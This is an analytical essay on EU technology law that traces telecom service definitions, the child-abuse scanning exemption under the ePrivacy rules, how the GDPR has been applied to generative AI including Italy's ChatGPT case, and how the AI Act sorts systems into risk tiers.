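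The first concerned SkypeOut, a paid feature that let Skype users call ordinary phone numbers. In 2011 the Belgian telecom regulator asked Skype to register it as an electronic communications service. Skype refused, because it transmitted no signals itself and relied on other operators to carry the calls. In 2016 the regulator fined it €223,454. While Skype was challenging the fine, another company in the Microsoft group registered a similar calling service in Belgium. Skype said important technical differences justified treating the two services differently.

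In *Skype v IBPT* (2019), the Court of Justice of the EU held that SkypeOut was an electronic communications service because Skype was responsible to its customers for the transmission, regardless of who owned the network. Skype had contracts with telephone carriers, paid them to complete the calls, and sold the service to its users, who had no contract with the carriers.

The Court disregarded the clause in Skype's terms disclaiming responsibility for transmission, reasoning that otherwise any provider could escape the regulatory framework by adding such a clause. The European Commission has taken a similar view of AI providers whose terms forbid high-risk uses that their advertising encourages.

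The Court also classified SkypeOut separately from the rest of the Skype software, because SkypeOut had a distinct purpose and worked independently. It accepted that text messaging and file sharing did not mainly convey signals, and apparently took the same view of free calls between Skype users. The same program could therefore contain one regulated service and several unregulated ones. This was a sensible way to classify a bundle of features, but it would be harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, whose uses do not come as separate features.

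The other case was about Gmail, which the German regulator had ordered Google to register. Google challenged the order. According to SCL's *CJEU* (2019), a case note, the Court acknowledged that Google takes an active part in sending messages, because its servers match email addresses to the right machines, split messages into packets and pass these to the open internet. But internet access providers and network operators then carry the packets, and the Court saw nothing else that made Google responsible to its users for that transmission. It left the final check on this point to the German court. Clifford Chance's *Google's Gmail does not constitute an "electronic communications service"* (2020) reports that the German court ruled for Google in February 2020.

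The two rulings are consistent, because Skype had contracts with carriers and Google had no equivalent. But they are a poor guide to what the services do for their users. An email and a phone call both carry one person's words to another, and a user has no reason to know about the contracts behind either. The German regulator's view was also reasonable on the text, since the recital that mentioned internet access also named "electronic mail conveyance services". The law firm Bird & Bird's commentary, *The Gmail judgment of the Court of Justice*, notes that the European Commission had sided with Google against the regulator.

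The definition did not become much clearer afterwards. The Court of Justice of the EU later treated web-based email as an electronic communications service, on the ground that it mainly involves conveying signals. The court cited the Gmail ruling in support, which is hard to reconcile with the result of that case.

### Defining a service by what its users do

By the time of these rulings, EU legislators had already replaced the definition. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2018/1972* (2018), known as the European Electronic Communications Code, lists three types of electronic communications service:

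- internet access services
- interpersonal communications services
- services consisting wholly or mainly in the conveyance of signals, which keeps the old test as one route into the category.

The important change was the second type, interpersonal communications services. These let a finite number of people exchange information directly and interactively over a network, and the people who start or join the exchange decide who receives it. This covers a phone call, an email or a group chat, but not a post that anyone can read. The version on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, excludes services where such communication is only a "minor ancillary feature" intrinsically linked to another service, which might include a chat window inside a game.

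The Code then splits these services by whether they use phone numbers. A *number-based* service connects to publicly assigned numbers or lets users communicate with them, as ordinary calls and text messages do. A *number-independent* service does neither. The Czech Telecommunication Office's guide, *Division of Electronic Communications Services*, explains the distinction to companies. SkypeOut would be number-based and Gmail number-independent. Regulators can tell that both are electronic communications services without studying their contracts.

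This is a better functional definition than the 2002 one. It depends on something users can observe, and the split lets legislators regulate a phone replacement more strictly than a messaging app. The FCC drew a similar line when it based its emergency-call rule on connection to the telephone network. However, *The two sides of the ECS coin*, an analysis by the law firm Stibbe, points out that the 2019 rulings still matter for the third type of service and that some of the Code's rules apply only to interpersonal services. Companies may therefore need to know which part of the definition covers them.

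The new definition probably excludes conversations with chatbots, because only one of the parties is a person. Within a few years of legislators broadening the category to include messaging apps, people were holding long private conversations with software. These can be as intimate as any email, but the confidentiality rules for communications services probably do not protect them in the same way.

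### How the wider definition reached child-abuse scanning

The Code's definition also determined the scope of the ePrivacy Directive of 2002, which requires electronic communications services to keep confidential both messages and *traffic data*, such as who contacted whom and when. The directive took its definition of "electronic communications service" from the telecom framework, so webmail and messaging apps came under its rules when the Code replaced the old definition on 21 December 2020.

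Some of these companies had been voluntarily scanning messages for child sexual abuse material. One method, *hashing*, reduces an image to a digital signature and compares it with signatures of known abuse images. Another uses AI classifiers to look for signs that an adult is trying to groom a child. Until December 2020 only the GDPR governed this processing. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on a temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) explains that providers could no longer rely on the GDPR alone after that. The ePrivacy Directive contains no provision on this kind of scanning, and although member states could have passed their own exceptions, not all had done so.

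The scanning became legally doubtful because legislators had corrected a telecom definition, though neither the scanning nor the harm it was meant to prevent had changed. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, fixed this in July 2021, almost seven months after the problem arose, by adopting Regulation 2021/1232, a temporary exemption from the confidentiality rules. They expected a permanent law on online child abuse to replace it, and the Commission proposed one in May 2022. Because negotiations on that law were still unfinished in 2024, Parliament and the Council extended the exemption until 3 April 2026.

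In December 2025 the Commission proposed extending the exemption for two more years, and the Council agreed without changes. Parliament wanted a shorter and narrower exemption, ending in August 2027. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026) reports that talks collapsed on 16 March. Ten days later Parliament rejected the Commission's proposal by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026), and the exemption lapsed.

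The day after the ePrivacy derogation lapsed, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat said they would continue scanning. Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue* quotes their complaint about the EU's "irresponsible failure" to give their tools legal certainty. For nearly four months, these companies scanned without the exemption that legislators thought they needed.

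Parliament and the Council restored the exemption in July. *Kommunikasjonsverndirektivet* (2026), from the Norwegian EU law tracker Europalov, lists the new law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1881, published on 28 July. It applies until 3 April 2028 and, at Parliament's insistence, excludes any communication to which *end-to-end encryption* "is, has been or will be applied". WhatsApp and Signal use this kind of encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message. The Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026) records that France voted for the text but objected that this wording was "very broad". The permanent law was still under negotiation in July.

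The exemption combines function and harm. It covers only number-independent services, and it lets companies scan only to find, report and remove child abuse. It also sets detailed conditions. For example, a person must confirm newly detected material before the company reports it to the police, and the company must delete the data within twelve months.

The episode was more than a drafting accident. People who send private messages have much the same interest in confidentiality as people who make phone calls, and few would accept a phone company listening to every call in search of crimes. The same 2026 regulation describes putting messaging under the same privacy rules as other communications as a decision by legislators. On that view, the new definition forced legislators to answer a privacy question that messaging companies had been able to avoid under the old one.

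But legislators had not answered that question when the definition changed, and the stakes were high for both privacy and child safety. The CADE Project's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse* (2026) cites a Commission figure that reports of newly created abuse material have risen more than 200-fold in three years, partly because of the misuse of AI. It would have been better to decide the rules on scanning first, or to delay the privacy change until those rules existed. Legislators who widen a definition shared by several laws need to check how the change affects each one.

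### The Digital Networks Act

In January 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the Code with a Digital Networks Act. Covington's *Seven Major Changes in the European Commission's Proposal* (2026) explains that the act would also consolidate several other telecom laws, including parts of the EU's rules on open internet access. The Code is a directive, which each member state has to write into its own law, while the new act would be a regulation that applies directly across the EU. It was still a proposal in March 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Digital networks act legislation* (2026).

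The Commission has changed the definitions much less than the rules around them. According to a summary on Global Law Experts, a legal website, the definitions largely follow the Code's, with additions for newer services such as satellite communications. Messaging apps would remain outside the *general authorisation* regime, under which telecom companies notify a regulator before they start business, according to Conventus Law. If Parliament and the Council keep these definitions, messaging will presumably stay under the ePrivacy rules too, and scanning will still need its exemption or a permanent law.

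The proposal also keeps the Code's power to impose a duty on some messaging services based on their effects as well as their function. Technology's Legal Edge's *Digital Networks Act* (2026), a law firm's blog post, says regulators could require a number-independent service to work with rival services if it reaches a "significant" size and threatens people's ability to reach one another. Regulators could consider only companies in that category, and whether the duty applies would depend on the threat to communication. The post also warns that the act may cover AI platforms and cloud services closely integrated with telecom networks, so companies that have never thought of themselves as telecom providers may have to check its definitions.

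## How has the GDPR, which names no technology, coped with generative AI?

EU legislators had to rewrite their telecom definitions as services changed, because each definition described a kind of service. The GDPR's drafters chose to regulate something much broader, the processing of personal data. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, four and a half years after the GDPR began to apply. National regulators then had to work out what a law written without chatbots in mind required of a chatbot company.

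### Why leave technology out of a law?

Recital 15 of the GDPR states that, to prevent circumvention, protection "should be technologically neutral and should not depend on the techniques used". If the law covered only searchable databases, for example, a company could escape it by keeping the same data in another kind of system.

Legal scholars were debating technology-neutral drafting long before language models. Bert-Jaap Koops wrote in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* (2006) that abstract wording lasts longer but makes it harder for people to tell what the law requires. He wanted legislators to make laws less technology-specific only as far as they still gave enough certainty. Chris Reed, in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality* (2007), pointed out that "technology neutrality" covers several aims. The GDPR comes closest to what he called technology indifference, where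 a law regulates conduct in the same way whatever tool people use. Reed also warned that drafters who pursue neutrality can end up with rules too vague to follow.

Two American scholars went further and defended laws that name technologies. In *The Argument against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010), Paul Ohm argued that a neutral surveillance statute gives the police new powers as new technologies appear, without legislators having to vote on them. A statute that names a technology goes out of date, which Ohm thought useful because it forces legislators to debate the law again. His argument applies less to the GDPR, under which new technology extends people's protection rather than the state's power over them. But companies can fairly complain that nobody debated the new duties the GDPR places on them as technology changes.

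Brad Greenberg's *Rethinking Technology Neutrality* (2016) studied American copyright law, which covers works in any medium "now known or later developed". He argued that legislators who use such wording still have to predict the future. Courts must decide how an old rule applies to something its drafters never imagined, and the answer is unknown until they do. This broadly describes what happened to the GDPR after 2022.

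### One broad activity, with risk and function inside it

The GDPR applies when an organisation processes personal data by automated means. *Personal data* is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and *processing* covers nearly everything done with it, including collecting, storing and deleting. Even harmless processing needs a *legal basis*, one of six permitted grounds such as consent or a contract.

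Some duties depend on risk. An organisation must write an impact assessment only if its processing is likely to create a high risk for people, and it need not report a data breach that is unlikely to create any risk. Regulators can fine an organisation for breaking a duty without showing that anyone was harmed, and the fine can reach €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But a person who sues for compensation must have suffered some damage beyond the infringement itself, as the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 in a case against the Austrian postal service.

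Article 22 is a functional rule inside this technology-neutral law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The drafters gave two examples, the automatic refusal of online credit applications and online recruitment without human involvement. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person contest the outcome and speak to a human.

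Companies might have avoided Article 22 by having one company calculate a score and another make the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. After a lender refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice rejected this argument in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the agency could deny having decided anything and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

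The Court widened Article 22 without any change to its text, and the effects go well beyond credit. A recruiter who pastes forty CVs into a chatbot and reads only the five it ranks highest is arguably making an automated decision about the other thirty-five. If she reads all forty properly and treats the ranking as one opinion, the rule probably does not apply. Lawyers will therefore argue about how much work the human did, much as telecom lawyers argued about what a cable company "offers". A vendor that sells rankings to employers can also no longer assume that Article 22 applies only to the employer.

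### Does a language model contain personal data?

Whether GDPR duties apply to a model depends on whether it holds personal data. A model consists of numerical parameters rather than records of people's names and addresses. But language models sometimes reproduce pieces of their training text, and some of that text is about real people.

In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority, which supervises many large technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland, asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) for a common answer on whether trained models are anonymous. Europe's national regulators, who make up the EDPB, had not agreed on one. In *Opinion 28/2024* (2024), issued that December, they declined to say that trained models are always anonymous but did not rule out that some are.

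Under the Board's test, a model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that somebody could extract personal data from the model itself, or obtain it through queries, on purpose or by accident, is "insignificant". This must hold for every person whose data went into training, allowing for all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Some models clearly fail the test, such as one that a developer has tuned on recordings of a person's voice to imitate it.

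This test is strict, and a developer will find it hard to prove that its model passes. The EDPB accepts evidence such as filtering of the training data, audits and simulated attacks, but notes that resisting known attacks is evidence only about those attacks. The result can also depend on who has access to the model, and a regulator may expect more testing of one that anyone can download than of one that only a company's employees can use. If the developer's documents do not support its claim of anonymity, the regulator can treat that as a breach of the duty to demonstrate compliance.

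Under a September 2025 ruling by the Court of Justice, whether data is personal depends even more on who holds it. *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P) arose from the failure of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that handles failing banks, collected comments from shareholders and creditors, replaced their names with codes, and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which could not match the codes to people. The EU institutions' data protection supervisor said the agency should have told the commenters about Deloitte.

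The Court held that data under such codes, which lawyers call *pseudonymised* data, may be personal data for an organisation that can identify the people but not for one that has no reasonable means of doing so. However, the Court judged the duty to inform people from the position of the agency that collected the comments, so the agency owed that duty whether or not Deloitte could identify the commenters.

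If the same reasoning applies to language models, a model could be personal data for the developer that still has the training set but not for a hospital that only sends it questions. Many deployers would then have fewer obligations, but outsiders would find it harder to tell which obligations each company has, because the answer would depend on the company's technical abilities.

### A legal basis for training

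It is easier to see how the GDPR applies to training, because a developer that collects web pages full of names is plainly processing personal data. The developer needs a legal basis and cannot realistically ask millions of strangers for consent, so developers usually rely on *legitimate interest*. This basis lets an organisation process data for its own purposes if it meets three conditions. Its interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. The processing must be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive method would achieve the same thing. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the organisation's interest.

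The EDPB accepted that building a conversational assistant can be a legitimate interest, but left regulators to assess necessity and the balance of interests in each case. To assess necessity, they should look at how much personal data the developer used and whether it could have managed with less. The balance of interests depends much on what people could reasonably expect. A line in a privacy policy does not prove that users expected the company to train on their posts, and people whose details somebody else put online may not know that the data exist.

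A developer that would otherwise fail the balancing step can add safeguards. The Board suggests replacing names and email addresses with invented ones, leaving out websites that object to scraping, and waiting between collecting data and training on them so that people have time to object. These suggestions are useful to engineers, but following them does not guarantee compliance, and the Board says its list is neither exhaustive nor prescriptive.

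The Board also left out some matters that may be more difficult. The GDPR generally prohibits processing *special categories* of data, such as health, religion and sexual orientation, with limited exceptions. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice held that if an organisation collects a mixed set of data in bulk and cannot separate the items, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. Nearly every large scrape of the web must contain such an item. Taken literally, the ruling would make most language models unlawful in Europe unless an exception applied. The Board cited the ruling but did not examine it further. It also left out Article 22, which matters most for the recruiter.

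In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused a consumer group's request to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts, and accepted legitimate interest as the legal basis under the GDPR. The ruling was preliminary and covered one company with particular safeguards, so a court elsewhere could decide differently.

### Accuracy and erasure

The GDPR requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to correct or erase errors. In 2024 a public figure complained that ChatGPT kept getting his birthday wrong. OpenAI replied that it could block answers about him but could not correct the date. In 2025 a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, complained to his country's regulator after ChatGPT produced a false story that he had murdered two of his children. The story included true details about his family and home town.

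OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT makes mistakes. A taskforce of European regulators concluded in 2024 that such warnings help but do not satisfy the GDPR's accuracy requirement. The European Data Protection Board later noted that a model can produce inaccurate personal data through statistical inference, so a false claim that a man committed a crime can still be his personal data. But accuracy was not among the principles the Board highlighted for regulators, and the Board did not explain how a developer could meet the accuracy requirement.

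Erasure is also difficult to apply to generative AI. People can ask an organisation to delete data that it processed unlawfully, and a regulator can order deletion without being asked. The most severe order the EDPB describes is to erase the whole training set or the model itself, if deleting part of the data is impossible and the order is proportionate. Short of that, a developer can retrain the model, filter its outputs or try *unlearning*, which is adjusting the trained model to remove the influence of particular data. The EDPB says unlearning techniques "attempt" to remove or suppress personal data.

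*The Digital Omnibus and AI*, a post on the German legal journal blog ztfr.eu, argues that the right to object to processing is also largely theoretical once the data are in a trained model, because there is no obvious way to remove one person's contribution. An objection is therefore most useful before training starts, when few people know they have a reason to object.

The GDPR's wording is neutral, but it reflects an assumption that organisations keep personal data in entries they can look up. The rights to correct and delete data make most sense under that assumption, which was true of most organisations when legislators adopted the law in 2016. A language model has no entry for a person's birthday, so if it gives the wrong date, its developer can only make that answer less likely or block it.

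### Italy's case against ChatGPT

The Italian regulator, the Garante, was the first to test the GDPR against a chatbot. On 20 March 2023 a data breach let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not informed people properly, had no legal basis for collecting their data for training, produced false information about them and did not check users' ages. OpenAI then blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy.

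In *ChatGPT interdit en Italie*, published the next day, the lawyer Étienne Wery (2023) argued that the Garante had acted in haste, given thin reasons and missed the fundamental questions about AI and the GDPR. The order nevertheless changed OpenAI's behaviour quickly. ChatGPT returned to Italy at the end of April, after OpenAI published more information about training, offered people a form for objecting to it and asked users to confirm their age.

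The investigation continued for more than a year. On 20 December 2024 the Garante announced a fine of €15 million, which Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) describes as the first under the GDPR for generative AI. The Garante found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on users' personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis, and had not been open with them about it. OpenAI also had to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media, according to Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces €15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025). The Garante announced the fine three days after the EDPB adopted its Opinion, but the decision was dated 2 November, so it had reached its view before the regulators agreed on a common approach.

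OpenAI challenged the decision in a Rome court, which suspended it in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026 (Cross-Border Data Forum, *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*, 2026). OpenAI no longer had to pay the fine or run the campaign, according to *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026), an announcement by the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

The court's reasons, published in May, concerned jurisdiction and had little to do with AI. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) explains that the court found Italy had no power to judge OpenAI, and did not clear the company. Under the GDPR's *one-stop-shop* rule, a company with a main establishment in one EU country answers mainly to that country's regulator for its cross-border processing. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT or when the Garante first intervened,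 but it set up an Irish subsidiary in 2024, during the investigation. The court held that the Garante lacked jurisdiction from then on.

So no court has decided, in this case, whether OpenAI trained ChatGPT lawfully. The Garante faulted OpenAI for not settling on a legal basis beforehand, but did not rule out that one could exist. The court's reasoning suggests that a company can end a national investigation by opening an office elsewhere in the EU before the regulator decides.

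The Garante still pursues chatbot companies that the Rome ruling does not protect. In July 2026 it fined Character Technologies, the American company behind the companion chatbot service Character.AI, €158,000. Radiocor's *AI* reports that the company gave users inadequate information, was late in completing its impact assessment and appointing an EU representative, and had weak age checks and safeguards for minors. Only companies with no establishment in the EU need such a representative, and the lack of one is presumably why Italy could act. The Garante was able to apply a technology-neutral law to a companion chatbot without a special category for companions. But it fined the company for failures of paperwork and safeguards, and the GDPR has no rule on what a chatbot character may say to a minor.

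### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. A sister proposal on the AI Act has already become law. Four of the proposed GDPR changes bear on AI:

- Pseudonymised data would not be personal data for an organisation that lacks reasonable means to identify the people.
- A new Article 88c would confirm that developers can rely on legitimate interest to train and operate AI.
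- A new exception would cover sensitive data that remain in a training set or model although the developer does not need them. It would have to remove what it finds. If removal meant re-engineering the model, it could instead stop the data from appearing in outputs.
- Article 22 would change too, in ways that would make automated decisions easier to justify.

The Commission said its change to the definition of personal data reflected the Court's case law. The EDPB and the EU institutions' data protection supervisor disagreed in a joint opinion of February 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, they thought the text would narrow the concept further than the Court had and might encourage companies to look for loopholes. The Council dropped the new definition in its first draft. It also dropped the changes to Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026)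 by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported in April that member states explicitly opposed the AI training clause. The clause was still missing from the compromise text of 21 May, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). It was back by early October, after Ireland took over the Council's presidency. On 21 October the Council adopted it as part of its negotiating position, numbered 88bis.

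Some governments objected on the ground set out in Recital 15, technological neutrality. In the Council of the EU's *Consultation on Omnibus VII (GDPR/P2B/ePrivacy) Digital rules* (2026), Latvia warned that an exception for a single technology could undermine the "technological neutrality embedded in the GDPR" and fragment the law. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Stroebele Romero, 2026) reports that Bulgaria and Estonia made the same objection to the training clause. Estonia, Austria and Germany voted against the Council's position, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). Germany's government had been pressing for larger cuts to the GDPR, so its vote is not evidence of concern for neutrality. It wanted to exempt "low-risk" organisations altogether, so that risk would have determined whether the GDPR applied to an organisation, and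 not only which duties it had.

People disagree about what the clause would do. The privacy group noyb argues that it would make nearly any use of personal data lawful "in the context of AI", which its founder, Max Schrems, calls "digital expropriation" in noyb's *AI* (2026). The group says that the safeguards the Council mentions, including the right to object, already apply to any processing. The legal commentary *Digital Omnibus* (2026) expects little practical change, since developers can already claim a legitimate interest and regulators would still assess each case. A recital in the version that governments discussed in March supports this milder reading, because it said that all the other conditions for legitimate interest still had to be met. But a court could also reason that legislators would not have written a special clause unless they wanted the balance to favour developers.

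The Council kept the existing definition of personal data and asked the EDPB for guidance on pseudonymisation. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the Council's position also contains safeguards for sensitive data in AI training. None of this is law yet. In October, the European Parliament's two lead negotiators, who disagree about how far to deregulate, were working through more than 1,500 amendments. Parliament expects to agree its position in February 2027, and only then can the two institutions negotiate a final text.

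### Did neutrality fail?

If neutral drafting is meant to cover new technologies, the GDPR succeeded. Italy's Garante could act against ChatGPT four months after its release, whereas the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply only in August 2025, more than two years later. In the meantime, the GDPR gave people in Europe some rights against AI developers, and a threat of fines made OpenAI change its product. A law that listed the data technologies of 2016 would probably have given them nothing until legislators amended it.

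Because the GDPR names no technology, it left uncertainty about how it applied to generative AI. In *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), the Brussels think tank CERRE argues that doubt about the legal basis for training has held back European developers, and it counts Article 88c as a gain for that reason. Companies with large legal budgets could train first and defend its legality later, while cautious ones had reason to wait. People whose data went into a model could not get a clear answer about whether that was lawful.

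Not all of this uncertainty came from neutral wording. The Garante's fine was overturned because of a rule about which country's regulator is in charge, and a detailed AI statute with the same rule would have had the same weakness. The training clause wasn't needed to bring AI within the law either, since legitimate interest already covered it. The Council wants to settle how to balance the interests of developers and the public. That is a political choice, and there is a good case for legislators making it openly instead of leaving it to regulators one investigation at a time.

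The GDPR did worse on accuracy and erasure. Regulators have a clear duty to enforce these rules, but developers have no reliable way to comply. More guidance on the existing text will not fix that. Legislators would have to say what an organisation owes someone when it cannot find or remove the personal data its system has absorbed. The Omnibus offers an answer for leftover sensitive data, which is to suppress it instead of removing it, but only if the system counts as AI.

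Legislators could have written this provision to cover any system from which an organisation cannot remove one person's data without disproportionate effort, and they could have made the rule on training with scraped pages equally general. By tying lawfulness to the use of AI, the Council has instead given companies a reason to describe ordinary data processing as AI. Recital 15 was meant to stop companies from escaping the law's duties by changing technique, but the new clause would lighten the duties of companies that do so.

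## How does the EU AI Act sort systems into risk tiers?

The GDPR applies to almost any handling of personal data, harmless or not. The AI Act's drafters wanted most AI systems to carry few duties, so they had to decide which ones deserved more. The European Commission describes the result as four levels of risk. The Act bans some systems, puts its fullest requirements on high-risk systems, makes certain others disclose that they are AI, and mostly leaves the rest alone. A provider can place its product by answering seven questions:

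1. Is it an AI system at all?
2. Does Article 5 ban it?
3. Is it a regulated product, or a safety component of one (Article 6(1) and Annex I)?
4. Is it meant for a use listed in Annex III (Article 6(2))?
5. If so, does an exception in Article 6(3) apply?
6. Does it profile people, which cancels the exception?
7. Does it have transparency duties?

Suppose a software company sells employers one tool that ranks job applicants and another that only books their interviews. The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, published in May 2026, discuss both kinds of tool.

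### Is it AI, and does the Act ban it?

Under Article 3, an AI system must *infer* from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The Act's recitals exclude programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people. If an employer's software rejects every applicant without a degree because a manager wrote that rule, the AI Act does not apply, no matter how many capable applicants are rejected. Article 22 of the GDPR probably does, because it covers fully automated decisions made by any kind of software. Whether the AI Act applies therefore depends first on a system's technique, and a booking tool that only looks for gaps in two calendars might not be covered. The rest of this example assumes that both tools are AI systems.

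Article 5 bans nine practices, by the Commission's count. Some bans apply whether or not anyone is harmed. For example, an employer may not use AI to read workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The bans on manipulating people and on exploiting vulnerabilities such as age apply only if the practice causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The newest ban, on "nudification" systems, applies from 2 December 2026.

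The ranking tool could break the emotion ban if it scored candidates on how nervous they looked in video interviews, since the European Commission reads "workplace" broadly. But the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system covers only systems that use *biometric data*, meaning data about a person's body or behaviour. The Commission counts how someone types as biometric data, but not what they type. A tool that judged a candidate's mood from the wording of a cover letter would therefore probably escape the ban, even though it could also lead to the candidate being unfairly rejected because of their perceived emotions.

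### Is it a regulated product, or part of one?

Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as those on toys, lifts and medical devices. That law must also require an outside body to assess the product before it goes on sale.

The safety-component route to high-risk status is closer to a test of harm than the other route. A component counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property, whatever the provider intended. Legislators rewrote the definition in July 2026 because, according to the recitals of the European Union's amending regulation, the old wording risked making more systems high-risk than the danger justified. A component that does not meet the failure test now qualifies only if its purpose is to prevent or reduce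 risks to health, safety or property. The amendment excludes systems used solely for purposes such as convenience, efficiency or user assistance, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

In a lift, for example, software that stops the doors from closing on a passenger has a safety function. Software that sends idle lifts to busy floors has no safety function, so it is a safety component only if a fault in it could hurt somebody.

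The same regulation made two other changes to the product route. If a product needs an outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference, its AI is no longer high-risk on that ground. Legislators also moved machinery to a separate part of Annex I, where most of the AI Act's duties do not apply directly. The Commission must write matching requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. AI that stops a factory robot when a worker steps too close can therefore still be high-risk, but its manufacturer's duties will be in the machinery law.

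The Commission must also decide by August 2027 where other product laws already protect people as well as the AI Act does, so that it can remove the duplicate duties. None of this affects the two recruitment tools, because neither is part of a regulated product.

### Is it meant for a listed use?

Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. To be high-risk under Annex III, a system must be intended for one of the specific uses listed under these areas, and the list is exhaustive. The employment entry includes systems for recruiting or selecting people, in particular by placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications or evaluating candidates.

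The ranking tool plainly belongs in the high-risk tier. The version in the European Commission's draft compares CVs with job descriptions or past hiring data and produces lists such as a "top 5". Recruiters can overrule it, but they start from its scores. The Commission says the "only relevant determinant" under Article 6(2) is whether a system's intended purpose includes a listed use. The provider has to decide this before the tool goes on the market, so it cannot wait to see how the rankings turn out.

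A provider also can't take its tool out of the high-risk class by requiring a recruiter to approve every ranking. The Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would be odd if providing that oversight exempted a system from the requirement.

A recruiter who reads all forty CVs carefully probably keeps her decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but the vendor of her ranking tool must still meet the AI Act's requirements. The AI Act's approach is easier to apply, because the vendor cannot know in advance how carefully each customer will read the CVs. It also treats a tool that recruiters barely consult the same as one they follow blindly.

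Whether recruitment software is on the high-risk list depends on who it works for. Software that an employment agency uses to match candidates to vacancies is high-risk. Similar software that a jobseeker uses to rank vacancies for herself is not on the list, and neither is a tool that helps her tailor her CV to a particular job. The Commission accepts that such tools may affect who gets hired, but the candidate, not the employer, controls them. The Commission does include a platform that ranks self-employed people, such as plumbers, for consumers who want to hire one.

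### Does an exception apply?

A system with a listed use can still escape the high-risk class. Under the European Commission's *Article 6* page, which reproduces the Act's text, it is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The provider must show that the system does one of four things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate documents.
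- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, such as the style of a drafted text.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, such as a teacher's inconsistent grading, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing files that an official will later read.

The booking tool performs a narrow procedural task. It proposes times that suit both sides, sends reminders and records requests such as a sign language interpreter, and the European Commission calls its purpose "purely logistical". The ranking tool's task is not narrow and procedural, because scoring people is a judgement about them. It is not preparatory either, because the tool produces a specific evaluation of each candidate.

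The four conditions in Article 6(3) describe tasks, although the phrase "significant risk of harm" makes the article look like a harm-based rule. According to the Commission's draft, risk is not assessed separately from these conditions, and a system that meets one of them may be exempt even though some risks remain. A vendor therefore could not exempt its ranking tool by producing ten years of evidence that it ranks fairly. The booking tool would presumably stay exempt even if it kept losing requests for interpreters and deaf candidates arrived at interviews they could not follow. Those candidates would have to rely on discrimination law.

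Small design choices can determine whether a tool is exempt or high-risk. Software that drafts a job description from qualifications a recruiter has chosen is exempt. If the software chooses the qualifications itself, it is high-risk, because they help determine who can get the job. The Commission also treats tools that work together as one system when their joint output materially influences a decision. Our vendor could sell its booking tool alongside the ranking tool and keep the exemption if the two were genuinely separable. The vendor would probably lose the exemption if the booking tool offered interviews only to the applicants with the highest scores.

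The draft is not entirely consistent in classifying systems by purpose alone. In the chapter on employment, the Commission tells providers of some borderline tools to consider the risk of discrimination, and it would treat a system for targeting job advertisements as high-risk if it "can lead to a risk of discrimination". This suggests that officials will consider likely harm when the wording of a use leaves them in doubt.

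### Does profiling cancel the exception?

A system with a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles people, even when it meets one of the four conditions. The AI Act uses the GDPR's definition of *profiling*, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their performance at work, health or reliability.

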